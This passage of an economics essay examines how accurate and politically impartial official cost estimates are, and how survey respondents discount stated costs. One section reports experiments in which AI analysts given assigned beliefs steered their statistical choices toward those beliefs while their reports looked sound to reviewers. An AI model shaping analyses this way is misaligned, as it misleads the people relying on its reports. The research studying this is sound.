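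Survey respondents usually haven't agreed to the procedure. If experts A and B commit to the classical model and get £246, they have a good reason to use that figure in their joint work. But a respondent who expects £500 made no such commitment, and even A and B don't have to believe that £246 is correct. An analyst can fairly report how many people would support the policy at the figure both experts agreed to use. The analyst needs separate evidence that the procedure produces accurate figures before saying that this is what the public would want if it knew the true cost.

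## How accurate and how impartial official estimates have been

Experts' cost estimates should replace respondents' beliefs only if they are usually more accurate and the estimators' politics don't influence them. Researchers have tested both conditions, but on surprisingly few cases.

### What regulations turned out to cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for environmental and workplace safety rules that had both a regulator's cost forecast and a later measurement of the actual cost. After searching the literature and consulting more than 50 experts, they found 25. Ten came from the EPA, eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the rest from California and abroad. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost was within its stated margin of error or, when the forecast was a single figure,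 within 25% of it.

| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The paper's abstract lists 12 forecasts as too high and 6 as too low, but those 6 are forecasts of cost per unit. Only two forecasts of total cost were too low, both for fairly small rules.

A rule can cost less than forecast because it achieves less than planned. When OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues identify four of the 12 overestimates as cases where compliance differed substantially from the plan. People who would have paid £300 for the full benefits of such a rule might not have been willing to pay £150 for the smaller benefits they got.

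Harrington and colleagues offer five explanations for the overestimates. The best known is new technology. In 1986, nobody could make the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning instead of ozone-damaging CFCs. Another is that people adapt. Officials expected one limit on a toxic chemical to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

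Regulators also misjudge how much there is to clean up, as OSHA did when it overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. They often soften a rule at the last minute without recalculating its cost. Some publish the highest plausible cost so that a court can't accuse them of ignoring the burden on industry. Finally, regulators correct more of the forecasts that are too low, because firms complain about those, while nobody has much reason to complain about forecasts that are too high.

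A published forecast may therefore differ from what the regulator's own experts think most likely. An analyst who wants the experts' best estimate should check whether the official figure was meant as one. Harrington and colleagues recommend that agencies publish a best estimate alongside any maximum estimate that the law encourages them to produce.

Their comparison also covers only direct costs, such as equipment and running expenses. In some economic models, the full cost of regulation to society is 30–50% higher than the direct cost, because regulation also changes prices, investment and what people buy. Suppose a regulator forecasts £250 a household and the direct cost turns out to be £200. The forecast was too high for the direct cost, but if these models are right, it was below the full cost of £260 to £300.

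### Why frequent overestimates need not show bias

Most later reviews also found that cost forecasts were too high more often than too low. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) lists several. In 2005, the US Office of Management and Budget compared forecasts with later costs for 40 rules and found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. A British review found five of eight forecasts too high and two too low. In a European Union review, four of five forecasts were at least double the actual cost.

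Simpson argues that the evidence doesn't support reducing official cost forecasts before using them, even though he worked at the EPA, which would find new rules easier to justify if everyone believed the forecasts should be reduced.

A forecast can be unbiased, meaning right on average, even if it is usually too high. Suppose a rule has a four-in-five chance of costing £80 million and a one-in-five chance of costing £180 million. A regulator who forecasts the expected cost, £100 million, will overestimate by £20 million four times out of five and underestimate by £80 million one time in five, so the errors average to zero.

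Costs are likely to be skewed in this way because total cost is often one uncertain number multiplied by another. Suppose a filter could cost £1 million, £2 million or £3 million, and one, two or three factories could need it, with every combination equally likely. The nine possible totals average £4 million, but five are lower and only three are higher, even though neither original number was skewed.

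Reviews also tend to divide each forecast by the actual cost and average the results, which can make unbiased forecasts look too high. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator correctly forecasts an average of 100. The ratio is 2 if the cost is 50 and two-thirds if it is 150, so the average ratio is 1⅓, which looks like an overestimate of one-third. If a rule turns out to cost almost nothing, its ratio becomes enormous and can dominate the average.

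Simpson therefore used a regression to test whether actual costs rose one for one with forecasts. Among the many rules that earlier reviews covered, he found only 18 with usable figures for both, and just one of those came from the EPA. The result was

actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast

An unbiased forecast would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The standard errors were 0.132 and 0.084, so Simpson couldn't rule out that the forecasts were unbiased. But the margin of error on the slope, roughly 0.77 to 1.13, also allows for a fair amount of bias in either direction. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns in its abstract that failing to find bias in limited and noisy data is not a strong reason to believe there is none.

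The size of the errors is clearer than their direction. Across the 18 rules, the forecast ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much. If A estimates that a policy costs £200, errors that large would put its true cost anywhere from £18 to £966. Some governments' forecasts are more accurate. Those for a set of Dutch environmental rules came to about €12 billion, 13% above the eventual cost, and one review credits this accuracy to good national statistics.

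This record supports correcting very inaccurate beliefs. If the Climate Change Committee's figure for net zero were as inaccurate as the worst underestimate in Simpson's sample, the true cost would be about 1% of GDP, far below the public's average guess of 28%. But A and B differ only by a factor of two, and experts have often been wrong by more than that, so their general record gives little help in choosing between A and B.

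### Projects that cost more than governments said

Official estimates for public construction projects, by contrast, tend to understate costs. Harrington and colleagues describe how Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works for decades, reportedly won approval for projects with forecasts he knew were far too low, then asked for more money when they were half built. A 1992 study of rail projects in eight American cities found that local officials had greatly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated building costs. There are exceptions, and one study of federal water projects found a tendency to overestimate costs.

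Honest estimates can also produce overruns. Suppose two designs for a bridge would each cost £100 million, and engineers are equally likely to estimate each at £80 million or £120 million. The government chooses the design with the lower estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is £80 million, so the estimate for the chosen design averages £90 million. On average, the bridge will therefore cost £10 million more than estimated, even though each estimate was unbiased before the government chose between them.

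The same selection may affect regulations, since governments are more likely to adopt rules that look cheap. Reviews of past forecasts can only include adopted rules, so they should contain a higher share of underestimates than forecasts in general. The many overestimates in these reviews are therefore more striking.

Harrington and colleagues point to a difference in incentives between building projects and regulation. An agency and its building contractor both want the project to go ahead, and neither wants attention drawn to rising costs. But if a regulator underestimates the cost of a rule, the firms that have to pay will complain. Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the EPA or OSHA systematically understated costs to get their rules approved, which some critics had suspected.

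A useful check is therefore to ask who would have noticed if an estimate were too low. Net zero includes both regulations and public projects. Boiler manufacturers will challenge a low estimate of what a ban on gas boilers would cost them, but a ministry and its contractors may both benefit from a low estimate for a new power line. Industry's own figures warrant at least as much caution. In one review that Simpson cites, 11 of 12 cost estimates, mostly from the affected industries, were more than double the eventual cost.

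### Forecasts of solar power and AI

When a technology changes quickly, experts can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from models that researchers use to advise governments on climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year.

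For a solar power system that cost £1,000 in 2010, the average projection implies a cost of about £770 in 2020, and even a fall of 6% a year implies about £540. The actual cost was about £200. This was below every projection, so neither averaging the models nor requiring a conclusion to hold under all of them would have helped. This history weakens Turver's complaint that the Climate Change Committee underestimates the future cost of renewables, but doesn't refute it, since past solar costs are a weak guide to the future cost of offshore wind.

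Forecasters have recently made a similar mistake about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, even though he had argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030. He predicted that AI systems would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September.

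The forecasts for 2025 alone look better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. They predicted 60% on a test of simple computer tasks. Epoch AI called that fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the score to 72.6%. Some forecasts were accurate, then, and the clear misses were underestimates.

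These errors affect estimates of both the costs and the benefits of slowing AI down. If AI improves faster than expected, a delay postpones larger economic gains, but it may also postpone larger dangers. Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' predictions of how capable AI will be. They are a weaker reason to prefer the specialists' 3% risk of extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

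These forecasts also show that a forecaster can be accurate without being impartial. The company leaders had the most to gain from optimistic forecasts, and theirs were the most accurate. An analyst who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have relied on worse forecasts. But the leaders might have been just as optimistic if progress had stalled, so their accuracy in one period is weak evidence that they will be right next time.

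### Whether researchers' politics affect their results

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used an earlier experiment to look for political bias in research. In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before they started, they said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

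On average, the teams that favoured immigration estimated that it had a small positive effect on support for social programmes (0.014), and those that opposed it estimated a small negative effect (−0.019). Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and academic discipline, the gap between the two groups' average estimates grew from 0.033 to 0.085.

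About two-thirds of the adjusted gap came from five choices, including whether to count all immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals, and whether to include data from 2016. Each choice is defensible, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Other researchers in the experiment reviewed the methods without knowing which team had used them or what results they had produced, and gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views.

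Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that only nine teams opposed immigration, that political views weren't randomly assigned, and that the original experiment wasn't designed to test for bias.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers behind the claim of ideological bias but rejected the claim. They found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the claim. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the results as Breznau had done in an earlier paper on the same data.

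A summary of the critique, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains why the four teams contributed nothing to the estimated effect of politics. The original analysis sorted teams by their members' disciplines and compared teams only within each category, so a team alone in its category had nothing to be compared with. The critics also ran 84 versions of the analysis and could not distinguish the effect from zero in 81 of them. The other three kept the original paper's main choices.

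The critics also object that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau had defended that adjustment by arguing that disciplines teach different methods and may shape political views. This is a reason to adjust for discipline, but it doesn't explain why leaving it out would hide most of the effect.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error false and say that nothing in the critique requires a correction. In a June preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that the critics have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which suggests that the critics may be biased too. That might be a reason to check the critics' work carefully, but it doesn't show whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

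The two sides may partly be arguing about the term "coding error", which may be too strong because sorting teams into narrow categories is a choice rather than a mistake. But a finding about 71 teams is fragile if it depends on how four of them are sorted. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, so whether the finding holds depends on which versions a reader considers reasonable.

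In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) criticises the standard of evidence on both sides. The original paper and the critique both marked results as significant if chance alone would produce them up to one time in ten, and the reply extended this to one in five. A threshold of one in 20 is more common, though economists often report one in ten as well. The original paper's main comparison, between pro- and anti-immigration teams, met the one-in-20 threshold. Gelman also thinks a result that misses a threshold can still be weak evidence, so the critique doesn't prove there is no bias.

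### The same test with AI analysts

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, could assign beliefs at random because their analysts were AI systems. They gave each system a short paragraph stating a belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each system tried 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. For each of four questions, including whether coffee is good for health, the researchers ran 20 systems with each of two opposing beliefs.

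On all four questions, the results followed the beliefs assigned to the systems. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first, but diverged as each side chose what to try next after seeing its early findings, and diverged further when each chose which model to report. When an early model showed that immigration slightly reduced support for welfare, a system with anti-immigration instructions accepted the result as evidence, while one with pro-immigration instructions attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

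A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real effect. Most of the reports also looked sound. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160, and most human reviewers agreed in 31 of the 40 they checked. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeated the immigration test with three AI models. Of the 18 analyses with anti-immigration instructions, 13 found a significant negative effect, while 9 of the 19 with pro-immigration instructions found a significant positive one.

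Miao and colleagues report that their AI systems reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers. This can't confirm that the human gap is real, which Auspurg and Brüderl dispute. An AI system told to hold a belief may also let it affect the analysis more than a researcher who actually holds it would. The experiment does show that a belief can change a result through a series of choices that each look reasonable, and that someone who reads only the final report will often miss the belief's influence.

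### What the spread of results means for a cost estimate

Neither side of the immigration dispute denies that the 71 teams got very different answers from the same data. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* describes the same problem in other tests. The same factor often had significant positive effects under some models and significant negative effects under others, even when researchers used standard methods and acted in good faith.

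Politics may therefore explain only a small part of the spread, in which case replacing partisan analysts with neutral ones would not reduce it much. A single study's margin of error also excludes most of the spread, because it is calculated as if the team had chosen the right model. If A reports £180 to £220, another competent team with the same data might report £300, and a respondent who believes £300 would not clearly be wrong.

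A government could commission several teams to estimate the same cost and publish all the results. AI makes this much cheaper: each analysis by Miao and colleagues' systems took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. They propose using many such runs to map the results that reasonable methods could produce, then checking where a reported result falls in that range. When they did this for the immigration study conducted by human researchers, 13.5% of the researchers' estimates were among the most extreme 5% of possible results. An official cost estimate that extreme would need a good explanation. But the AI systems could all make the same mistake, as the solar models did, so a result near the middle could still be wrong.

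### Comparing expert and public errors

None of these reviews shows how well the public would have forecast the same outcomes, and an inaccurate expert can still be closer to the truth than a respondent. Suppose the government forecasts that a policy will cost £200 a household, a typical respondent expects £500, and the cost turns out to be £320. The government was off by £120 and the respondent by £180, so using the official figure would still have made the respondent's belief more accurate. If the cost had been £380, the respondent would have been closer.

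Douenne and Fabre came close to this comparison in France, but they measured respondents' errors against their own model of a tax that the government never introduced. A better test would record official and respondents' forecasts before a policy starts and compare them with what households later pay. It would have to cover many policies, since one accurate forecast could be luck, and report national and household costs separately, since respondents know more about household costs.

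Governments would need to check costs routinely, but few have much reason to. Simpson notes that forecasters who review their own work can at best learn that they did their job competently. Choosing the policies at random would help, because researchers now tend to study those with easily available data. Rules that use market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, are rare, but they made up eight of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues found. Regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight.

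Even a careful reviewer can't observe what households would have spent without the policy, so any figure for the actual cost is partly an estimate. Independent auditors could reduce disputes by agreeing on the method before the results come in.

The same reviews could test for political bias more directly than the immigration experiment did. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programmes, so a gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams can't show which side was further from the truth. If forecasters stated their views on a policy before estimating its cost, a later review could show whether supporters guessed too low, opponents too high, or both.

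## Whether respondents believe and use the figure they are given

Even an accurate cost estimate can't correct people's beliefs if they don't accept it. Scenario questions can also fail, because people who agree to suppose a cost may keep thinking about the one they expect. In either case, an analyst who assumes they used the stated cost will misjudge how much they value the policy.

In 2002, the economist Patricia Champ and colleagues published a survey about preserving a property near Boulder, Colorado, as open space. *Stated Preference Analysis of Public Goods* (Flores and Strong, 2004) describes how respondents said whether they would vote for the purchase at a stated cost, and then whether they thought the tax would really be that amount. Of the 626 people who answered the referendum question, 42% doubted the figure, with 38% expecting to pay more and 4% expecting to pay less. When the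 question was about a voluntary donation instead of a tax, 63% doubted the figure.

These answers don't show how much more people expected to pay, or whether their doubts changed their votes. Flores and Strong built a model to work out when such doubts would matter.

### How partial belief distorts an answer

Suppose a respondent comes to the survey expecting a policy to cost p, without being sure of it. The survey then gives a stated cost, s. Flores and Strong assume that the respondent treats s as evidence about the true cost and combines it with p using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the believed cost is

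b = k × s + (1 − k) × p

The credibility weight, k, lies between 0 and 1:

k = variance of the prior expectation / (variance of the prior expectation + variance of the stated cost)

Each variance measures how far the respondent thinks that figure could be from the truth. If respondents think both figures could typically be £100 out, k is 0.5. If they think their own could typically be £200 out and the survey's £100, k is 0.8. So k can be low because people distrust the survey or are very confident in their own estimate.

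If k is 0.5, the respondent who would pay £300 but expects a cost of £500 will refuse at a stated £200, because the believed cost is still £350. The highest stated cost they would accept is the one that makes b equal to w:

s = (w − (1 − k) × p) / k = (£300 − £250) / 0.5 = £100

An analyst who takes the answers at face value will conclude that the policy is worth only £100 to this person. Subtracting w from both sides gives the general error:

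error = (1 − k)(w − p) / k

Here the error is −£200. If the respondent had expected a cost of £100, it would have been +£200, and they would have appeared willing to pay £500. For the respondent who expects £500, the error shrinks to −£50 if k is 0.8 and disappears if k is 1. But if k is below 0.4, they will refuse the policy even when told it is free, because they still believe it costs more than £300. Such low values are realistic, since people in Roth and Wohlfart's experiment moved only about a third of the way towards a professional forecast.

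If k is zero, the stated cost has no effect. Flores and Strong suggest that this could explain why some survey respondents say yes to every cost and others say no to every cost. Someone who refuses to pay £1 for cleaner air may value it highly but not believe it would cost them only £1.

A doubter's answer misleads the analyst only when w, the most they would pay, lies between the stated cost and the cost they believe. Someone who would pay up to £600 will say yes whether they believe the cost is £200 or £350, and someone who would pay only £150 will say no in both cases. Flores and Strong conclude that doubts could bias a survey's average in either direction. In the Boulder survey, far more people expected a higher cost than a lower one, so the average is more likely to be an underestimate.

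Doubt can also flatten a support schedule. Suppose true support is 55% at £200 and 40% at £400, as in the earlier example, but everyone expects £500 and has a k of 0.5. The survey will record about 44% at £200 and 38% at £400, so the dispute between A and B will seem to matter much less than it does. The policy will appear to lose its majority at about £33 instead of £267. This may partly explain why support for an American carbon fee only halved when the stated cost rose from $1 to $100 a month, though the same pattern could appear if people cared little about the size of the bill.

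The model assumes respondents think their answers will affect whether the policy goes ahead. This belief gives them a reason to vote based on the cost they expect rather than the one the survey asks them to suppose. If a survey is obviously hypothetical, people may find it easier to accept the stated cost, but they have less reason to think carefully about their answers.

### Doubts about restoring Florida's wetlands

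Hwang's *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation* analyses a 2020 survey of Floridians about restoring roughly 15,000 acres of wetlands in Tampa Bay. Each person saw a one-time cost between $50 and $1,200. Of the 1,057 who voted yes or no, 37% thought they would pay the stated cost, 26% expected to pay less, 15% expected more, and 22% didn't know. Only 27% believed both the stated cost and the promised acreage.

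According to the abstract, these perceptions changed estimated willingness to pay by up to +61% and −82%. The −82% is the difference between people who accepted both the cost and the acreage, at $6,109, and people who expected a higher cost and less wetland, at $1,128. The +61% is a mistake, because people who accepted the acreage but expected a lower cost had an estimated willingness to pay of $3,697, which is 61% of $6,109 and therefore 39% lower.

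This result contradicts Flores and Strong's model, which predicts that people who expect a cost lower than the stated one will be more likely to vote yes than people who believe it. They were less likely to, though more likely than people who expected a higher cost. Perhaps people who doubt the stated cost, in either direction, also doubt that the project will go well. Or people who like the project may be more willing to accept what the survey says about it. Hwang can't separate these explanations because the doubts weren't randomly assigned.

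The dollar amounts are not very reliable. Support was 62% at $300 and 61% at $1,200, so the estimate of $6,109 depends on guessing what people would do at costs far above any in the survey. Hwang also warns that some respondents may have misread a payment "added to their tax return" as a refund. But these problems don't change the finding that nearly two-thirds of voters did not accept the stated cost.

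### When people adjust the question to fit themselves

Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, distinguish three ways people can respond when a survey contradicts what they believe. They can accept the survey's version, reject the whole question, or change the details to fit their own case and answer without saying so. This last response, scenario adjustment, is the hardest to detect because the answer looks normal.

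Their example is a man whose relatives developed heart disease at 50. A survey asks what he would pay for a test that reduces his risk from the age of 70, and he may answer as if the benefit would start at 50. The survey they analysed showed American adults pairs of such tests at various prices and asked them to choose one test or neither. After each choice, it asked when they would begin to value the benefits of each test highly, with "never" as one option.

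Cameron and colleagues used the answers to correct the estimates. They let each number in their model of people's preferences, θ, vary with the adjustment:

θ = θ₀ + θ₁ × N + θ₂ × D

N is 1 if the person expected never to benefit and 0 otherwise. D is the gap in years between when the person expected the benefit to start and when the survey said it would. After estimating all three parts, they set N and D to zero. This leaves θ₀, their prediction of the preferences people would have shown if they had accepted the survey's timing.

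For illnesses that would start immediately, the correction mostly raised willingness to pay. For one long, fatal illness, a 60-year-old's estimated willingness to pay to reduce the risk by one in a million rose from under $1 to $6.93. For illnesses 20 years away, the correction lowered almost every estimate. So using uncorrected answers could undervalue programmes with immediate benefits and overvalue those with distant benefits.

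The same method could work for cost. The survey would ask what cost each person had in mind, and D would be the gap between that and the stated cost. But people who dislike a programme may be more likely to say they will never benefit from it. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustments and willingness to pay may influence each other in this way. If they do, setting N and D to zero won't give exactly the right answer.

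The man with the family history may also be right about his own risk. Setting his D to zero helps the analyst learn how much he values avoiding illness at different ages, but anyone deciding whether the test is worth it for him should still use the age of 50. Similarly, Cameron and colleagues say that an analyst who wants to know what people would choose with full information should correct for these adjustments, but one who wants to predict what they will buy may not need to, since people probably adjust sellers' claims in shops too.

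People can also doubt that a policy will deliver what it promises. In *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, a person's stated value is what they would pay for certain delivery multiplied by the chance they give of delivery. Someone who would pay £300 for a policy that was sure to work, but gives it a 60% chance, will pay only £180, so they will refuse it at £200 even if they fully believe that is the cost. An analyst who asks only about cost could mistake this person's doubt that the policy will work for indifference to its benefits.

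### Two German experiments on information

Germany amended its building energy law in September 2023 to phase out oil and gas heating. The law was unpopular, and many politicians and journalists blamed poor communication. *Public Support for Environmental Regulation* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann, 2025) tested this explanation on 2,668 homeowners and landlords in early 2024. One group read a balanced summary of the law, two groups read shorter extracts that made it seem strict or lenient, and a control group read nothing.

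Everyone then took a quiz of 12 statements about the law. The control group averaged 6.2 correct answers, barely better than guessing, and the full summary raised the average by about one. But when people rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the law was sensible, the full summary changed the average by only −0.04, with a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.10. It also had no significant effect on which heating people planned to use or how much of €100 they would give to a climate charity. People who ranked the environment as the government's top priority rated the law almost 0.9 points higher than others.

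Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann conclude that opposition comes from differences in what people want rather than from a lack of information. Their experiment can't establish that for cost, because the summary mentioned subsidies of up to €10,000 and fines of up to €50,000 but not what a new heating system would cost a household. Cost clearly mattered, since people keeping oil or gas gave the expense of switching about a quarter of the weight among their reasons. One extra correct answer is also a small change in knowledge. If each further answer had the largest positive effect the data allow, learning five more facts could raise the rating by about half a point.

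The effects of the summary's good and bad news may also have cancelled each other out. Homeowners who knew about the subsidies tended to like the law more, while those who knew about the fines tended to like it less.

A later experiment shows how this can happen with cost. In *Information, Justice and Public Support for Carbon Tax-and-Dividend Policies*, Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,870 Germans about raising the carbon price on heating and transport fuels from €45 to €200 a ton. They first asked respondents what the increase would cost their household, then gave some of them a personal estimate of the net cost, based on their home and travel. The estimate subtracted a dividend that returned either 20% or 80% of the revenue to the public in equal payments.

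With the 20% dividend, personal estimates raised support by 10 points among people who had overestimated their costs and lowered it by 9 points among those who had underestimated them. Overall support rose by less than one point, so an analyst who looked only at that average would have wrongly concluded that people don't care about the cost. With the 80% dividend, support rose by 12.5 points among the overestimators and fell by about 4 points among the underestimators, though the fall could have been chance.

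Among people who had also watched a one-minute video explaining the policy, adding the personal estimate made no significant difference, even when Bohmann and colleagues separated overestimators from underestimators. The video alone had raised support by about 6.5 points, so it may already have corrected some of the same fears. About half of the respondents in the main comparison gave no initial cost estimate, which is a problem for any model that assumes everyone starts with one.

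### What people do when economists agree

In Flores and Strong's model, people should give a figure more weight if experts agree on it. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, tested how far agreement among economists changes public opinion. They compared a panel of 41 leading economists with surveys that each covered about 1,000 American households. On average, the two groups' rates of agreement with a statement differed by 35 percentage points. The gap was largest for the claim that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy standards for cars. About 93% of the economists agreed with that claim, compared with 23% of the public.

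In a later survey, respondents heard before answering that nearly all economic experts agreed with each statement. Support for the carbon tax over car standards rose from 23% to 26%. The share who thought the NAFTA trade agreement had been good for Americans rose from 46% to 51%. The share who thought stock prices were hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%, even though all the economists had said they were. With samples of this size, sampling error could explain the first change and possibly the second, but not the third.

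Seventy percent of the public knew that car standards would raise car prices, so ignorance of the trade-off doesn't explain the carbon tax result. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred the standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% would. Of the rest, 51% said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they didn't trust experts.

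So these people had a reason to expect a higher cost than the economists, who assumed that the government would return the revenue. If an analyst tells a sceptical respondent that the net cost is £200, a figure that includes a £300 rebate, the respondent may still expect to pay £500 because they doubt the rebate will come. Citing more economists who support the £200 figure won't help much.

Other evidence suggests that agreement among economists has some influence. Johnston and Ballard (2016), in *Economists and public opinion*, found small to moderate changes in opinion across five economic issues, and only lukewarm trust in economists. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* reports that the general public's views tend to influence people at least as much as economists' views do. It also finds that people who are made to feel ignorant become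 more receptive to economists, which fits the credibility model. Making people less sure of their own estimate increases the variance of p, so k rises even if they trust the experts no more.

### Distrust, motivated reasoning, or values

People who still oppose a policy after hearing a cost figure may distrust the figure or whoever is responsible for keeping to it. They may also be engaging in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it suits what they already want to believe. Or they may believe the figure but oppose the policy for reasons that don't depend on it.

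In the French carbon tax survey, far more people accepted bad news about their household than good news. This pattern fits motivated reasoning, but distrust of the government could also produce it. A household can gain from the tax only if the government keeps paying the dividend, so someone who distrusts the government should find the bad news easier to believe.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann report that people who use fossil heating tend to think the law does less for the climate, and they suggest motivated reasoning as an explanation. The causation could also run the other way, since people who doubt that a heat pump helps the climate have less reason to buy one. In Bohmann and colleagues' experiment with the 20% dividend, good and bad news changed support by similar amounts, which counts against the idea that people ignore unwelcome news.

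The evidence of selective belief is clearer when the source has a political label. Jacobsen's *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?* reports a 2017 online experiment in which 1,443 Americans chose between two policies, such as a carbon tax and a biofuel standard, in each of five areas. When they had no research to go on, 43% of their choices were for the policy that economists tend to think more efficient. Hearing that research had found this policy more cost-effective raised that share by 12 points if the research came from a nonpartisan organisation, 6 points if from a liberal one and 4 points if from a conservative one. People tended to ignore research from the other side. Even this could be honest distrust, because a liberal may have good reason to think that a conservative think tank chooses its assumptions to suit its politics.

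Some of the opposition probably never depended on cost, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some people in both the French survey and Bohmann and colleagues' experiment changed their minds when their expected costs or gains changed. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, if nobody gave both kinds of distrust as a reason, about 29% of those who preferred car standards rejected a tax with a promised rebate for some other reason. Some of them may think it unfair to tax people who have to drive to work, whatever the average household pays.

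Distrust has the best direct support of the three, because many people gave it as their reason when asked. People can't always explain their own opinions, though, and "I don't trust the government" is an easy thing to say about a tax they dislike. An experiment could separate the explanations better by randomly giving people figures above or below their own estimates, then measuring both what they believe and what they support. If people distrusted the source, their beliefs would move too little in both directions. If they were engaged in motivated reasoning, their beliefs would move mainly towards figures that suited their existing views. If cost never mattered to them, their beliefs would change but their support wouldn't.

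### Survey designs that help

Asking people what cost they assumed is the easiest improvement. Hwang asked only whether respondents expected to pay more or less than the stated cost, but asking for an amount is much more useful. Suppose our respondent reports a believed cost of £350 after hearing £200, and £450 after hearing £400. The stated cost rose by £200 and the believed cost by £100, so k is 0.5, and p must be £500. If the highest stated cost they accept is £100, their believed cost at that point is £300, which is the correct value of w.

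The main risk is that people who have just voted no will report a high cost to justify their vote. A researcher could test for this by asking half the sample what they believe the cost is before they vote and the other half afterwards, then comparing the answers. Cameron and colleagues found that follow-up questions can change estimates substantially, but no experiment described here checked corrected answers against what people actually paid.

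It also helps to use costs that people might believe. Flores and Strong propose choosing a local project with a known total cost and varying the share that local taxpayers pay, with the federal government paying the rest. If a $10 million project has 50,000 local taxpayers, they would pay $200 each if they covered all of it and $100 if they covered half. Federal taxpayers would pay only a few cents each, so every version is realistic. This doesn't work for net zero, because there is no larger group of taxpayers to pay the rest, and the total is what A and B disagree about.

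Naming sources from opposing sides should help if they support the same figure, since people tend to ignore only the side they disagree with. Jacobsen's results make this plausible, but he tested one source at a time. If A's allies say £200 and B's say £400, naming both could move people's beliefs further apart, because each side would believe its own source. It would be safer to ask both to endorse a single statement, such as "the cost will probably be between £200 and £400". A nonpartisan source may work even better, if people on both sides accept that it is nonpartisan.

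There is less evidence for telling respondents how uncertain the estimate is. Hwang cites a 2018 study by Christian Vossler and Scott Holladay, which found that surveys using payment cards or open-ended questions need to describe the cost as uncertain to give people a reason to answer honestly. That result concerns people's incentives, not whether they find the figure credible. Someone who expects £500 might trust a survey more if it gives the cost as "£200, but possibly as much as £400", or might remember only the £400. A researcher could test this by giving half the respondents the single figure and half the range, then asking both groups what they expect to pay.

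## Whether values can be inferred separately from beliefs about cost

Researchers can ask people in a survey what cost they had in mind, but an AI system that learns from what people buy, how they vote or which answers they prefer often has data only on their choices. It must then infer both what people value and what they believed about the cost. Choices alone don't contain enough information to do this, so every method that separates values from beliefs adds an assumption or another kind of evidence.

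### Why choices alone don't reveal willingness to pay

People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually model the chance that someone will say yes. A standard formula is

chance of yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − b) / σ))

Here σ measures how erratic the person's answers are. The chance is 50% when w equals b, and rises as w moves further above b. It depends only on σ and the difference between w and b, so adding £100 to both leaves it unchanged, however many times the person answers.

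If σ is £100, each of these three people says yes 12% of the time:

| w | b | w − b | Corrected answer at A's £200 | Corrected answer at B's £400 |
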